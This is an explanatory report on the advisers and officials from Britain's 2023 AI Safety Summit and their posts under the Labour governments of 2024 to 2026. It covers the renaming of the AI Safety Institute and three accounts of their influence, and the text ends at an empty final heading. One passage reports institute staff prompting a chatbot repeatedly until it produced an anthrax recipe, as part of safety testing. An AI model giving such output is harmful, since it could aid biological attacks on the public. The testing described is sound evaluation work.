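# Summit-era AI advisers and officials under Britain's Labour governments, 2024 to 2026

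## The people behind the 2023 summit and the policy change that followed

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government, under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak, hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It was the first international summit on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. In the months around the summit, the government set up a research taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute. A small group of officials and outsiders ran the whole effort. The Conservatives lost the general election of 4 July 2024 to Labour, and Keir Starmer became prime minister. Andy Burnham, also of Labour, replaced him in July 2026.

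When a new party takes office in Britain, it brings its own ministers and political staff but keeps nearly everyone else. Several people who had helped to run the 2023 summit, or the taskforce and institute around it, held posts with a say in AI policy after the 2024 election. Some stayed where they were, some were promoted, and at least one left and came back. Meanwhile, Labour moved policy away from leadership on AI safety and towards economic growth, the adoption of AI across the economy, and national security. These people may have softened that move, helped to bring it about, or had little influence on it. Judging which requires knowing what each of them did in 2023, and in what sort of post.

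### From taskforce to institute

The taskforce began as a project about growth at least as much as safety. Ministers first mentioned it in March 2023, in an update to the government's foreign and defence strategy, and on 24 April Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, put an initial £100 million into it. They named it the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learn from huge amounts of data and can do many different tasks. According to the government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go on infrastructure for these models and on buying them for public services, with pilots to start within six months. Donelan described safety and reliability as the greatest capability Britain could develop, but her reason was that people and businesses would not adopt systems they did not trust.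 The rest of the announcement is about productivity, "sovereign" capability and global competition, so Labour's growth language of 2025 was not a clean break.

Career officials did much of the early work. The Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge lists the new taskforce among the tasks of Sam Cannicott's team at the Office for AI, the unit then responsible for AI policy. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines under an outside chair with a direct line to the prime minister. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth was a technology investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and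 the technology secretary, and he agreed to give up personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. By then Sunak had promised to host a summit, and safety research in the run-up to it had become a key focus for the coming months.

Among DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants, Hogarth found only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. The Taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) measured its recruitment in collective years of frontier experience, with over 50 years after eleven weeks. Hogarth kept using this odd measure, giving 150 years in his second report, of 30 October (Hogarth, 2023), and 168 by the following January. His third report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), put the headcount at only 23 technical researchers.

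The same first report, dated 7 September 2023, announced the change of name to Frontier AI Taskforce. Twelve days later, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the new name acknowledged the unit's role in evaluating risk from frontier systems that might threaten public safety and global security. But his statement, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), still gave the taskforce the jobs of developing safety research, strengthening British AI capability and finding uses for frontier models in the public sector.

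The taskforce was legally part of DSIT, although Hogarth liked to describe it as a start-up inside government and ministers had promised it the same delegated authority as the Vaccine Taskforce. DSIT's permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, answered for the taskforce's spending, and DSIT ministers answered for it in Parliament. Treasury controls applied to it as to any other part of the department. Hogarth could go straight to the prime minister, but the taskforce he chaired would pass with the department to whoever won the next election.

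The summit was narrower than its title suggests, focusing on dangers that the most powerful AI systems created or made much worse. The government's example was the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity. On 4 September it published five objectives: a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, a process for international cooperation, measures that companies should take, joint research including the evaluation of models, and a showcase of the good that safe AI could do. Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the event, discussed the results with MPs on 8 November and said that in the summer his team would probably have been content just to put AI safety on the international agenda (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

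All 28 countries attending the summit, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a common statement about the risks of frontier AI. They also commissioned a report on the state of the science, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and South Korea and France agreed to host further summits. In a separate session, without China, nine AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. Clifford told the committee that the declaration created no formal obligations and that the companies could in theory abandon the testing agreement the next day.

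Alongside the summit, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission of minimising surprise to Britain and humanity from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions were to test advanced systems, do foundational safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. The institute would not be a regulator, certify systems as safe, or be responsible for companies' decisions to release them. Emran Mian, the DSIT director general who appeared beside Clifford, put the funding at £100 million over two financial years, with a promise to keep it at that level until the end of the decade. The founding paper made that promise subject to continued need.

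According to that paper, the taskforce's other two jobs, finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capability, would "remain in DSIT as policy functions". From November 2023, safety therefore had an institute with its own name, chair and budget, while work on growth and adoption continued in the department.

### Who did what in 2023 and early 2024

Matt Clifford was the chief executive of Entrepreneur First, an investor that helps people found technology companies, and the chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. He was advising Sunak and Donelan on the design of the taskforce from April 2023, though accounts of his government career, such as The Stack (2025), often begin in August. On 10 August, the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations* named him and Jonathan Black as the prime minister's representatives, with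 the task of bringing governments, companies and experts to an agreed approach. Black, a former deputy national security adviser who had represented Britain in G7 and G20 negotiations, was on leave from the civil service for an Oxford fellowship. In September Clifford also became vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, which linked the summit team to Hogarth's researchers. His summit job ended on 10 November 2023. When an MP asked why he was not going on to the new institute, he said that his shareholders' patience was not infinite.

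Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur who had worked for the Conservative minister Michael Gove and for the Vote Leave campaign, was Sunak's adviser on AI in 10 Downing Street from 2023 until July 2024. He was also one of Britain's two lead negotiators for the Seoul summit of May 2024. How much he did is harder to establish than for the others. The UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, an official biography, credits him with leading Britain's AI strategy, including the 2023 summit and the founding of the institute, and the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* makes much the same claim. But people usually supply the material for their own biographies, and ministers did not mention him when they presented the 2023 summit's leaders that August.

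Ollie Ilott also came to the taskforce from Downing Street, but as a civil servant. He had run the domestic side of the prime minister's private office, the team of officials who manage a prime minister's business. Before that, he had led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team and worked on Brexit. By 7 September 2023 he was the taskforce's director, in charge of the civil servants who worked alongside the researchers. He stayed on when the taskforce became the institute, so the UK government's *Ollie Ilott* lists him as a founding director. The government had planned to recruit a chief executive, but a year later Ilott, as director, signed the institute's anniversary review with its chief technology officer.

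That officer was Jade Leung. She has a doctorate in AI governance, and Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) records that she worked on governance at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023. She joined the taskforce in October 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit, but did not become chief technology officer until the spring of 2024, when the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced her appointment. From early 2024 she shared the scientific leadership with three research directors, Yarin Gal, Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield.

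Nate Burnikell, the least known of the group, was head of safety in the Foundation Model Taskforce before it became the institute, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. He was a career official who had joined the civil service through an internship for students from poorer backgrounds, and had worked on the COVID-19 response and the Homes for Ukraine refugee scheme.

### Which posts end with a government

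These people held different kinds of office, which determined how much each could do and whether an election would remove them.

| Kind of office | What the holder does | Does it end with the government? | Example from the summit period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Takes decisions and answers to Parliament for them | Yes | Michelle Donelan |
| Special adviser | Gives a minister political advice; may not control public money | Yes, by law | Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff |
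| Permanent civil servant | Prepares options, runs teams and budgets, carries out decisions | No | Ollie Ilott, Nate Burnikell |
| Outside expert on a fixed term | Does one defined job | Ends with the job or on a set date | Matt Clifford, as summit representative |
| Outside adviser, often unpaid | Advises when asked; has no staff or budget | Not automatically, but lapses if ministers stop asking | Academic members of the taskforce's advisory board |
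| Non-executive chair or board member | Sets direction, challenges, speaks in public; does not manage day to day | Not automatically; usually has a fixed term | Ian Hogarth |

Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, a special adviser's appointment ends when the minister who made it leaves office, or just after a general election if that comes sooner. Booth-Smith's dates in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The Rt Hon Liam Booth-Smith*, October 2022 to July 2024, match Sunak's as prime minister.

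De Zoete does not fit the scheme well. He had been a special adviser under Gove, but Trendall (2026) reports in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* that his Downing Street post under Sunak was a civil service position. Formally, the post could have continued after the election, but it ended that month, presumably because the job was to advise one particular prime minister. He had also been a non-executive member of the Cabinet Office board since 2020, and that appointment ended in 2024 too, although the Conservatives had given him a second term.

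Leung, by contrast, had come from industry into a team within a department, and her post, like Ilott's, continued through the election. Neither needed an invitation from Labour to remain, so their presence after July 2024 does not by itself show that Starmer's ministers wanted to continue the summit's approach. The later promotions and returns, however, involved a choice by somebody in the new government.

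The public record also reveals more about people in some roles than in others. The Civil Service Code obliges officials to carry out the decisions of the government of the day, whatever they think of them, and their advice to ministers normally stays private. An official who signs a document supporting a new policy may have urged it, accepted it or argued against it. Outside advisers and non-executive chairs are freer to publish their views but have less control over how the department uses its money and staff.

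### The events that mark the shift

Four events usually serve as evidence that Labour moved away from leading on AI safety:

- On 13 January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations by Clifford for growth, computing power and the adoption of AI.
- On 11 February 2025 Britain, like the United States, refused to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third meeting in the series that began at Bletchley.
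- On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials, AISI.
- Labour promised before the 2024 election to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, and Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, welcomed plans in November 2024 to give the institute a basis in statute, but Starmer left office in July 2026 with no such bill before Parliament.

Clifford is credited with writing the Action Plan. The other three were decisions for ministers, and their dates alone do not link them to anyone from the summit era.

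The delayed bill is limited evidence of a policy change, because Sunak had not legislated either. In May 2024 Hogarth described the view that premature or overly broad regulation could damage innovation as one of the core tenets of the government's strategy, and noted that Britain had introduced no new law. Labour made a bolder promise to legislate than the Conservatives had, but failed to keep it, which left Britain roughly where Sunak had left it. The Paris refusal and the new name, by contrast, were departures from what the Conservatives had done.

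The institutions changed again when Burnham took office in July 2026. DSIT, the department that had housed the taskforce and then the institute, ceased to exist, and AISI moved to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce there, separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce that Hogarth chaired in 2023. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that in August de Zoete became AISI's director and Burnikell its chief strategy officer.

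## Posts held by summit-era people from July 2024 to December 2026

The election of July 2024 had little immediate effect on who ran the AI Safety Institute. Ollie Ilott remained its director, Jade Leung its chief technology officer and Ian Hogarth its chair, and Nate Burnikell stayed in a senior job there. Of the prominent officials and advisers from the summit period, only Henry de Zoete left with Sunak. The larger moves came in August 2025 and in the summer of 2026, after Burnham replaced Starmer.

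### From the institute to the centre of government

Ilott rose furthest. In July 2025, five months after the British institute he directed dropped "safety" from its name, he became chair of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links state AI safety bodies in several countries. According to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, the members elected him at a meeting in Vancouver to fill a vacancy left by Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the American institute under President Biden.

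He soon stopped running the institute. In August 2025 he became DSIT's interim director general for AI, one rank below the permanent secretary. His UK government biography lists AI opportunities and the institute as the post's responsibilities. The two had been separate since November 2023, and he, a founding director of the institute, was now responsible for both.

When DSIT closed in July 2026, Ilott moved again. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported on 10 August that he would lead Burnham's new unit in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC). The unit's stated aims are to transform public services and to drive growth and the adoption of AI. According to Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026), the new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it politically and attends cabinet. The unit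 reports to him and to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, who heads the civil service, and it sits with the first secretary of state, Louise Haigh. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. Ilott therefore runs the staff of the government's most prominent AI unit, but several more senior people have more say over its decisions.

Leung became Starmer's AI adviser on 15 August 2025 and kept her job at the institute, holding both posts for thirteen months. According to the official notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she reported directly to him and to the technology secretary and split her time between Number 10 and the institute.

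On 23 September 2026 the government announced that Jade Leung would give up both posts at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She had served Burnham for little more than two months. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she would become the institute's vice-chair, security adviser to the AI Taskforce and a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She kept formal ties to the two most important bodies in AI policy, but no longer led the institute's technical work or advised the prime minister day to day.

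Burnikell's appointment as the institute's chief strategy officer was an internal promotion. According to the UK government's biography, he had held leadership posts there from its beginning, most recently as deputy director of its Research Unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical research and evaluation teams. In August 2026 UKTN reported that he and de Zoete would "join" the institute, and described Burnikell's latest work as having been with DSIT. The institute was part of DSIT until that summer, which would explain the confusion.

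Sam Cannicott, who had worked on the taskforce before it had a chair, became interim director for AI opportunities in DSIT, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Sam Cannicott*. He had previously led the Office for AI as deputy director. The page is undated and still describes the Foundation Model Taskforce as a recent announcement, so little besides his job title seems to have been updated. Labour used the word "opportunities" for its plan and for the DSIT unit that worked on it, which suggests that he took the post after the election. The move to a growth role was probably not a great change for him, given the taskforce's early interest in growth.

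### The chair, the diplomat and the adviser who came back

Hogarth's tenure depended on renewals, at least one of which came under Labour. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records a first term from 12 June 2023 to 11 December 2024 and a further period due to end on 9 December 2025. His first term thus ended five months after the election, and the government kept him for another year when it could have let him go without dispute. The institute changed its name during that year, and he remained as chair.

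In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still listed Hogarth as chair, although his term was recorded as ending in December 2025. It is more likely that his term had been extended again than that the page was out of date, because the page correctly listed the interim director and Leung's second job. The September 2026 notice that made Leung vice-chair did not name the chair, and Hogarth's position at the end of the year remains unconfirmed.

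Jonathan Black, who represented Sunak at the summit alongside Matt Clifford, returned to government but not to a post devoted to AI. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Jonathan Black* lists him as its Heywood Fellow for 2024. At some point after the fellowship he became deputy national security adviser in the Cabinet Office, according to an undated biography, the Aspen Security Forum's *Jonathan Black*, which lists the fellowship and the summit among his earlier jobs. This must have been a second spell, since he had held a post with that title from 2019 to 2022. By June 2026 he had left government again and, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black*, held fellowships at Ditchley and Columbia University and advised businesses and investors on geopolitics and AI. No public evidence connects his national security job to the turn in Labour's AI policy towards national security.

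De Zoete spent the first 20 months of the Labour government outside it. The Oxford Martin School made him a senior adviser and visiting fellow of its AI Governance Initiative, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI. In March 2026 he rejoined the civil service as a part-time AI and investment adviser in DSIT, and kept the fellowship. He wrote when he announced the move, "This government has made great strides on AI and tech". Josh Simons, a Labour MP who had until recently been the minister for digital identity, publicly welcomed him despite his years with Gove and Vote Leave.

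Trendall asked DSIT about his hours, salary and grade, whether it had advertised the post and whether it had considered other candidates. DSIT replied only that the appointment had complied with civil service recruitment rules. His return is good evidence that Labour ministers wanted someone from Sunak's circle if they sought him out, but weaker evidence if he won an open competition. Five months later he became director of the institute.

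### Two newcomers to AI policy

Adam Beaumont and Patrick Vallance had long government careers and held important AI posts under Labour, but neither counts as a summit-era person.

Beaumont ran the institute between Ilott and de Zoete. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. According to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, he also led an AI research laboratory and took part in the response to major terrorist incidents. He became interim director in the autumn of 2025. The move appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The institute confirmed his appointment only after Transformer asked about it.

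In the reshuffle of September 2025, Liz Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary, and Narayan became the minister responsible for the institute. Within about two months, the institute had Beaumont as its new director, a new junior minister and a new secretary of state, and its chief technology officer was dividing her time with Downing Street. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. His year in charge is the only period since 2023 when nobody from the summit era directed the institute. He arrived after the institute changed its name, so he cannot have caused its turn to security, though he may have strengthened it.

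Vallance is harder to classify. He was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and Starmer's science minister from the day after the election until 22 July 2026, according to Government Technology's *Lord Vallance appointed chair of AI Taskforce*. He was chief scientific adviser when the government created the Vaccine Taskforce, which both Sunak's and Burnham's ministers took as a model for their AI taskforces. But he left that post before the summit, his published career includes no job in Sunak's taskforce or the institute, and he came to Burnham's taskforce as a former Labour minister.

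The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) presented his appointment as putting AI at the very centre of government for the first time. That is true of the unit's location, but Sunak's taskforce also had direct access to the prime minister, and de Zoete had worked on AI in Downing Street.

### How many held AI posts at four dates

The table covers seven people who worked on the summit, the taskforce or the institute in November 2023. It excludes ministers and special advisers because they all lost their posts at the election. A person counts on a given date if they held a central government post whose title or published duties specifically concerned AI. Part-time and unpaid posts count, as do commissions to do one defined job, such as Clifford's work on the Action Plan.

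| Person | November 2023 | November 2024 | November 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollie Ilott | Director of the taskforce, then the institute | Director of the institute | Interim director general for AI, DSIT | Head of the AI Taskforce |
| Jade Leung | On the taskforce's staff | Chief technology officer of the institute | Prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer | Vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce |
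| Nate Burnikell | Head of safety in the taskforce | Leadership post in the institute | Leadership post in the institute | Chief strategy officer of the institute |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the taskforce, then the institute | Chair of the institute | Chair of the institute | Unconfirmed |
| Henry de Zoete | Prime minister's adviser on AI | None | None | Director of the institute |
| Matt Clifford | Prime minister's summit representative | Author of the Action Plan | None | None |
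| Jonathan Black | Prime minister's summit representative | None | None | None |
| **Number in AI posts** | **7** | **5** | **4** | **4, or 5 with Hogarth** |

The number could only fall or stay level, because the seven were chosen for their roles in 2023. It is not a retention rate for the whole team, because the table leaves out less senior people, such as the researcher Nitarshan Rajkumar, and officials with much wider responsibilities, such as the DSIT director general Emran Mian. Including Cannicott would probably add one to some of the columns, but no date is available for his promotion.

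The count also excludes the institute's research directors because their work was scientific, though the distinction is not sharp, since Leung and Burnikell also led technical teams. An undated team page that AISI published before it changed its name lists all three research directors, Gal, Irving and Summerfield. If that page describes autumn 2024, including them would raise the November 2024 count from five to eight. Irving and Summerfield were still there in June 2026, by which time Irving was chief scientist, so the November 2025 count would be at least six.

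The table also leaves out posts held only between its four dates. Clifford's time as the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, from January 2025 until the summer, appears in no column, and de Zoete's months in DSIT fall between the last two. The evidence for the December 2026 column is also uneven. De Zoete and Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors of the institute on 30 November, but the evidence for Ilott dates from August and for Leung from September.

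With those limits, the table shows fewer people in better posts. In November 2024 four of the five still held the posts they had when the Conservatives left office, and only Clifford owed his to a Labour decision. By December 2026 all four people confirmed in post had gained their posts under Labour, including the top official jobs in the AI Taskforce and the institute, so inertia cannot explain their positions. But ministers did not necessarily make each choice. Senior officials usually make civil service appointments, and people who had worked on frontier AI inside government since 2023 were strong candidates whatever their connection with Sunak.

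### The duties in the appointment notices

The three formal notices, two for Leung and one for Clifford, are the best public evidence of what ministers wanted from these people. De Zoete's duties in DSIT are described instead in Trendall's report, which includes a government spokesperson's statement.

| Appointment | Growth, adoption or investment | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clifford, AI Opportunities Adviser, January 2025 | Grow the AI sector, support adoption, attract talent and entrepreneurs, strengthen sovereign capability | Nothing |
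| Leung, prime minister's AI adviser, August 2025 | Help to "unlock the benefits" of transformative AI, in support of economic growth | "Prepare for the impacts" of transformative AI |
| De Zoete, AI and investment adviser, March 2026 | Attract investment, help British technology firms to grow, deal with investors and business leaders | Nothing specific |
| Leung, vice-chair and security adviser, September 2026 | Prepare for the "opportunities" of advanced AI | Advise on AI safety and security, prepare for the "challenges" of advanced AI |

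Clifford's notice, *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025), is the most detailed. Besides the duties in the table, it gave him an ambassadorial role inside and outside government, including with leading AI companies. In 2023, when he negotiated for Sunak on AI safety, he had dealt with those companies over testing for extreme risks. Now he would deal with them to help carry out his own Action Plan. The post was unpaid and reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The notice gave him no duty to advise Starmer on AI safety, perhaps because the institute already existed to deal with risk.

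Leung's first notice is vaguer. Preparing for the impacts of transformative AI could mean guarding against dangerous systems, helping people whose jobs disappear, or both, and the government did not explain which. The notice also mentions economic growth and the Plan for Change, the Starmer government's programme of targets, which appears in Clifford's notice too. Press officers wrote such phrases into announcements on many subjects, so the wording alone is weak evidence of how she spent her time. Narayan's tribute in September 2026 is more useful. He thanked her for building up the institute, securing an AI agreement between Britain and Ukraine, and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. The growth language in her first notice therefore did describe work she carried out, although her career until then had been in AI governance and safety.

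De Zoete moved in the opposite direction. The government hired him to bring in investment, although DSIT also expected him to represent Britain at international forums and help inform AI policy. Before the end of the summer, he was running the institute that tests frontier models for danger. Ilott was responsible for both safety and growth from August 2025, and Leung worked on both, so it is hard to sort these people into safety and growth camps by job title.

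Of the three notices, only the one from September 2026 lists AI safety among the subjects on which the holder would advise. It appeared two months after Burnham took office, but a notice for a security adviser could hardly have left out security, and the aims of his AI Taskforce, which started in July, were weighted towards growth as heavily as those in Clifford's notice.

### The vacant adviser's post

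Leung's departure left Burnham without an AI adviser in Downing Street, and the Cabinet Office promised a new one "in due course". He was still looking a month later. EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), relaying a Guardian report of 22 October, described a job that would involve preparing for AI's effects on work, especially for new graduates in professional services, and advising on frontier AI and the use of AI in public services. This description gave employment more attention than any of the earlier notices had.

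The public record up to 2 December 2026 contains no announcement of a successor. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributed his concern to conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. Two days later The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quoted Politico's Andrew McDonald, who called Narayan the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander". De Zoete, Clifford and Leung had each advised a prime minister on AI from 2023 onwards, with a gap of some months after the 2024 election. By December 2026 the post of prime minister's AI adviser had been empty for two months, and only de Zoete of the three still had a full-time government job in AI.

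## Three accounts of what the continuity did

There are three rival accounts of what difference the summit-era advisers and officials made, since their posts alone do not show it. On the moderation account, they softened Labour's turn to growth by preserving the AI Safety Institute and its work on extreme risks. On the recasting account, they helped that turn by lending the growth programme the authority they had earned on safety and by accepting a narrower idea of what safety covered. On the politics account, they mattered little, because ministers, elections and pressure from Washington decided the policy, and ministers then picked advisers to suit it.

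Campaigners and academics have argued much of the recasting account in print, though usually about Matt Clifford or the institute rather than the whole group. Journalists tend to assume the politics account when describing what Labour did. Nobody seems to have argued the moderation account in full, so the case for it rests on what officials did and on remarks made in arguments about other things. All three could be partly true. Ministers may have chosen the direction while officials influenced how far policy moved, and the same officials may have protected one part of the institute's work and given up another.

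### The moderation account

Clifford sat on the advisory board of the institute that Ilott, Leung and Hogarth were still running after the election. According to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), he joined the board on 3 November 2023 and was still a member in February 2025, so he belonged to it throughout the time he wrote the Action Plan and ministers considered it. The institute's work assumed that the next models might be dangerous in ways nobody could foresee. Clifford explained why to MPs less than a week after the summit, in a hearing transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, and said neither governments nor developers could tell beforehand what those models would be able to do.

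After the election the institute looked vulnerable. One of Labour's first moves on AI was to cancel a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh to save money, and *Shifting the UK's AI Focus*, by Natasha Buckley and Pia Hüsch of the defence think tank RUSI, mentions other cuts to AI research at the time. A government short of money and eager for growth could have cut the institute too, or turned it into a body for promoting AI. The second idea had public supporters. On the day the institute changed its name, Ayesha Bhatti, head of digital policy for Britain and the EU at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, accused the government of "doubling down" on narrow risks in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025). She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using the technology. Her complaint is useful evidence that the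 institute had kept its old purpose, because she wanted more growth policy and had no wish to flatter the institute.

By the spring of 2026 that was still true. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four of the institute's experts sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. The institute had about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, and it had found serious safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public that April because it feared what the model could do to computer networks, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing.

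Believers in moderation also have to show that the people made the difference, and they can point to the voluntary basis of the testing. Clifford told MPs that the access agreements with the first three companies were "hugely complex" because they touched on trade secrets, intellectual property and security. Under the agreements, the companies would not use the government's test questions in any future version of a model. A regulator can order a company to hand something over, but the institute needs companies to see cooperation as worthwhile, so staff whom they know and respect, such as Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, are unusually important. Had she and her colleagues left in the summer of 2024, Britain might have lost its access even with the budget intact. Foreign partners seem to have valued the same people, since they elected Ilott to chair their international network.

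This case is weakened by the fact that a government devoted to growth and national security had its own reasons to keep the institute. Any government would want to know whether a chatbot can help someone make anthrax. The institute also brought prestige. In *Labour's AI Action Plan*, the academic critic Dan McQuillan (2025) observed that the plan cited it as proof that Britain already led the world, and ministers are unlikely to abolish an institution they promote in this way. The institute's success also did not depend on a director from the summit era. When Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ to run it in 2025, MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* treated the appointment as a step away from safety, yet Mythos arrived while he was in charge.

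One can answer that Leung was still chief technology officer in April 2026, and that ministers had something to boast about only because she and her colleagues had built it. This has some force, but they did most of that work before the election, so it does little to show that they changed any decision by a Labour minister. Evidence that they had persuaded ministers to drop a proposal to cut or convert the institute would be stronger. None has come to light, though such an episode might well have stayed hidden.

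### The recasting account

On the recasting account, the institute's survival helped make the shift easy to win support for. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, came close to making this connection in his foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. He wrote that Britain had a particular responsibility to lead the world in seizing the opportunities of AI, "as we have done on AI safety", and that this was why commissioning Clifford had been one of his first acts in office. Buckley and Hüsch thought that Clifford "gives credibility to Labour's business-friendly ambitions", but they had in mind his standing among start-ups rather than his work on the summit. Their remark therefore supports the claim that Labour borrowed authority, but not that it borrowed it from safety experts.

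The evidence is better on how the meaning of safety changed. When Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he said its work would not change, but tied that work to crime, defence and the economy. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a team on criminal misuse, joint work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The department also expected the institute to raise public confidence in AI and so speed up its adoption. Ten days later, in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle presented controlling risk as a condition for everything in the Action Plan. Hogarth, the institute's chair, vouched for the continuity, saying its "focus from the start has been on security", according to UKAuthority, a news service on public-sector technology.

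Hogarth was mostly right. The institute's early research concentrated on serious dangers to the public, and Emran Mian, the DSIT director general, told MPs in 2023 that the head of GCHQ sat on the advisory board. But the institute had also worked on bias, and the government now announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

In November 2023 Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons committee, asked Clifford whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," Clifford answered. To rebut reports that the summit had ignored such harms, he described a demonstration that the institute had given there. Its staff changed the clues to a user's social class in a prompt, and the model gave less ambitious advice to someone who seemed to be working class.

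Civil-society groups criticised the change at once. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects people and society, said he was "deeply concerned" and pointed to scandals over biased AI in countries including Australia and the Netherlands. He said in a statement reported by LBC that the government had promised to deal with such harms through the AI Safety Institute, and that it was now unclear whether anyone would. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told UKTN (2025) that the new name was another "downgrade of ethical considerations", and that security and transparency supported each other. In Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, an investigation of Clifford's business interests, Gina Neff of Cambridge made the wider complaint that many people in civil society were frustrated by their lack of access to those who made technology policy.

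ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* cites a 2024 Financial Times report in which critics complained that Clifford was unelected and too influential, and that he cared too much about extreme dangers and too little about bias, inaccuracy and copyright. By 2025 critics more often complained that he served the technology industry. On the recasting account these criticisms are consistent, because a policy focused on catastrophe and a policy focused on growth can both neglect people harmed by biased systems, such as someone turned down for a flat.

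Criticism in Parliament began before Labour won. At the 2023 hearing, Clark listed what the Biden administration was requiring of American agencies that used AI, from facial matching to tenant screening, and asked where the British equivalent was. Mian replied that safety did include present harms, but that existing regulators could deal with them under their existing powers. Clark pointed out that the government's standard for disclosing public-sector use of algorithms was voluntary and had produced six reports in more than a year. Kyle later wrote to the Commons committee, by then chaired by Chi Onwurah, about the institute's new name (UK government, 2025). He said that others were already dealing with bias and freedom of speech, and that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute.

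Clark's exchange with Mian suggests that the summit's officials had always put everyday harms second, but if so, Labour had less to change. There is also no public evidence that Hogarth, Ilott, Leung or Clifford proposed dropping bias from the institute's work. Kyle announced that decision, and a chair quoted in a minister's press release will nearly always support the minister's decision.

Defenders of the recasting account can reply that summit-era figures did not need to propose the change, only to make it look harmless. Hogarth was free to say nothing or to step down, and his words let ministers present a new remit as the old one. His endorsement may not have helped much, though, since the best-informed critics ignored it and Kyle hardly needed it to rename part of his own department. The case is firmest on a modest point, that the institute's chair publicly accepted a remit that excluded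 something Clifford, speaking for the summit, had called a safety risk.

### The politics account

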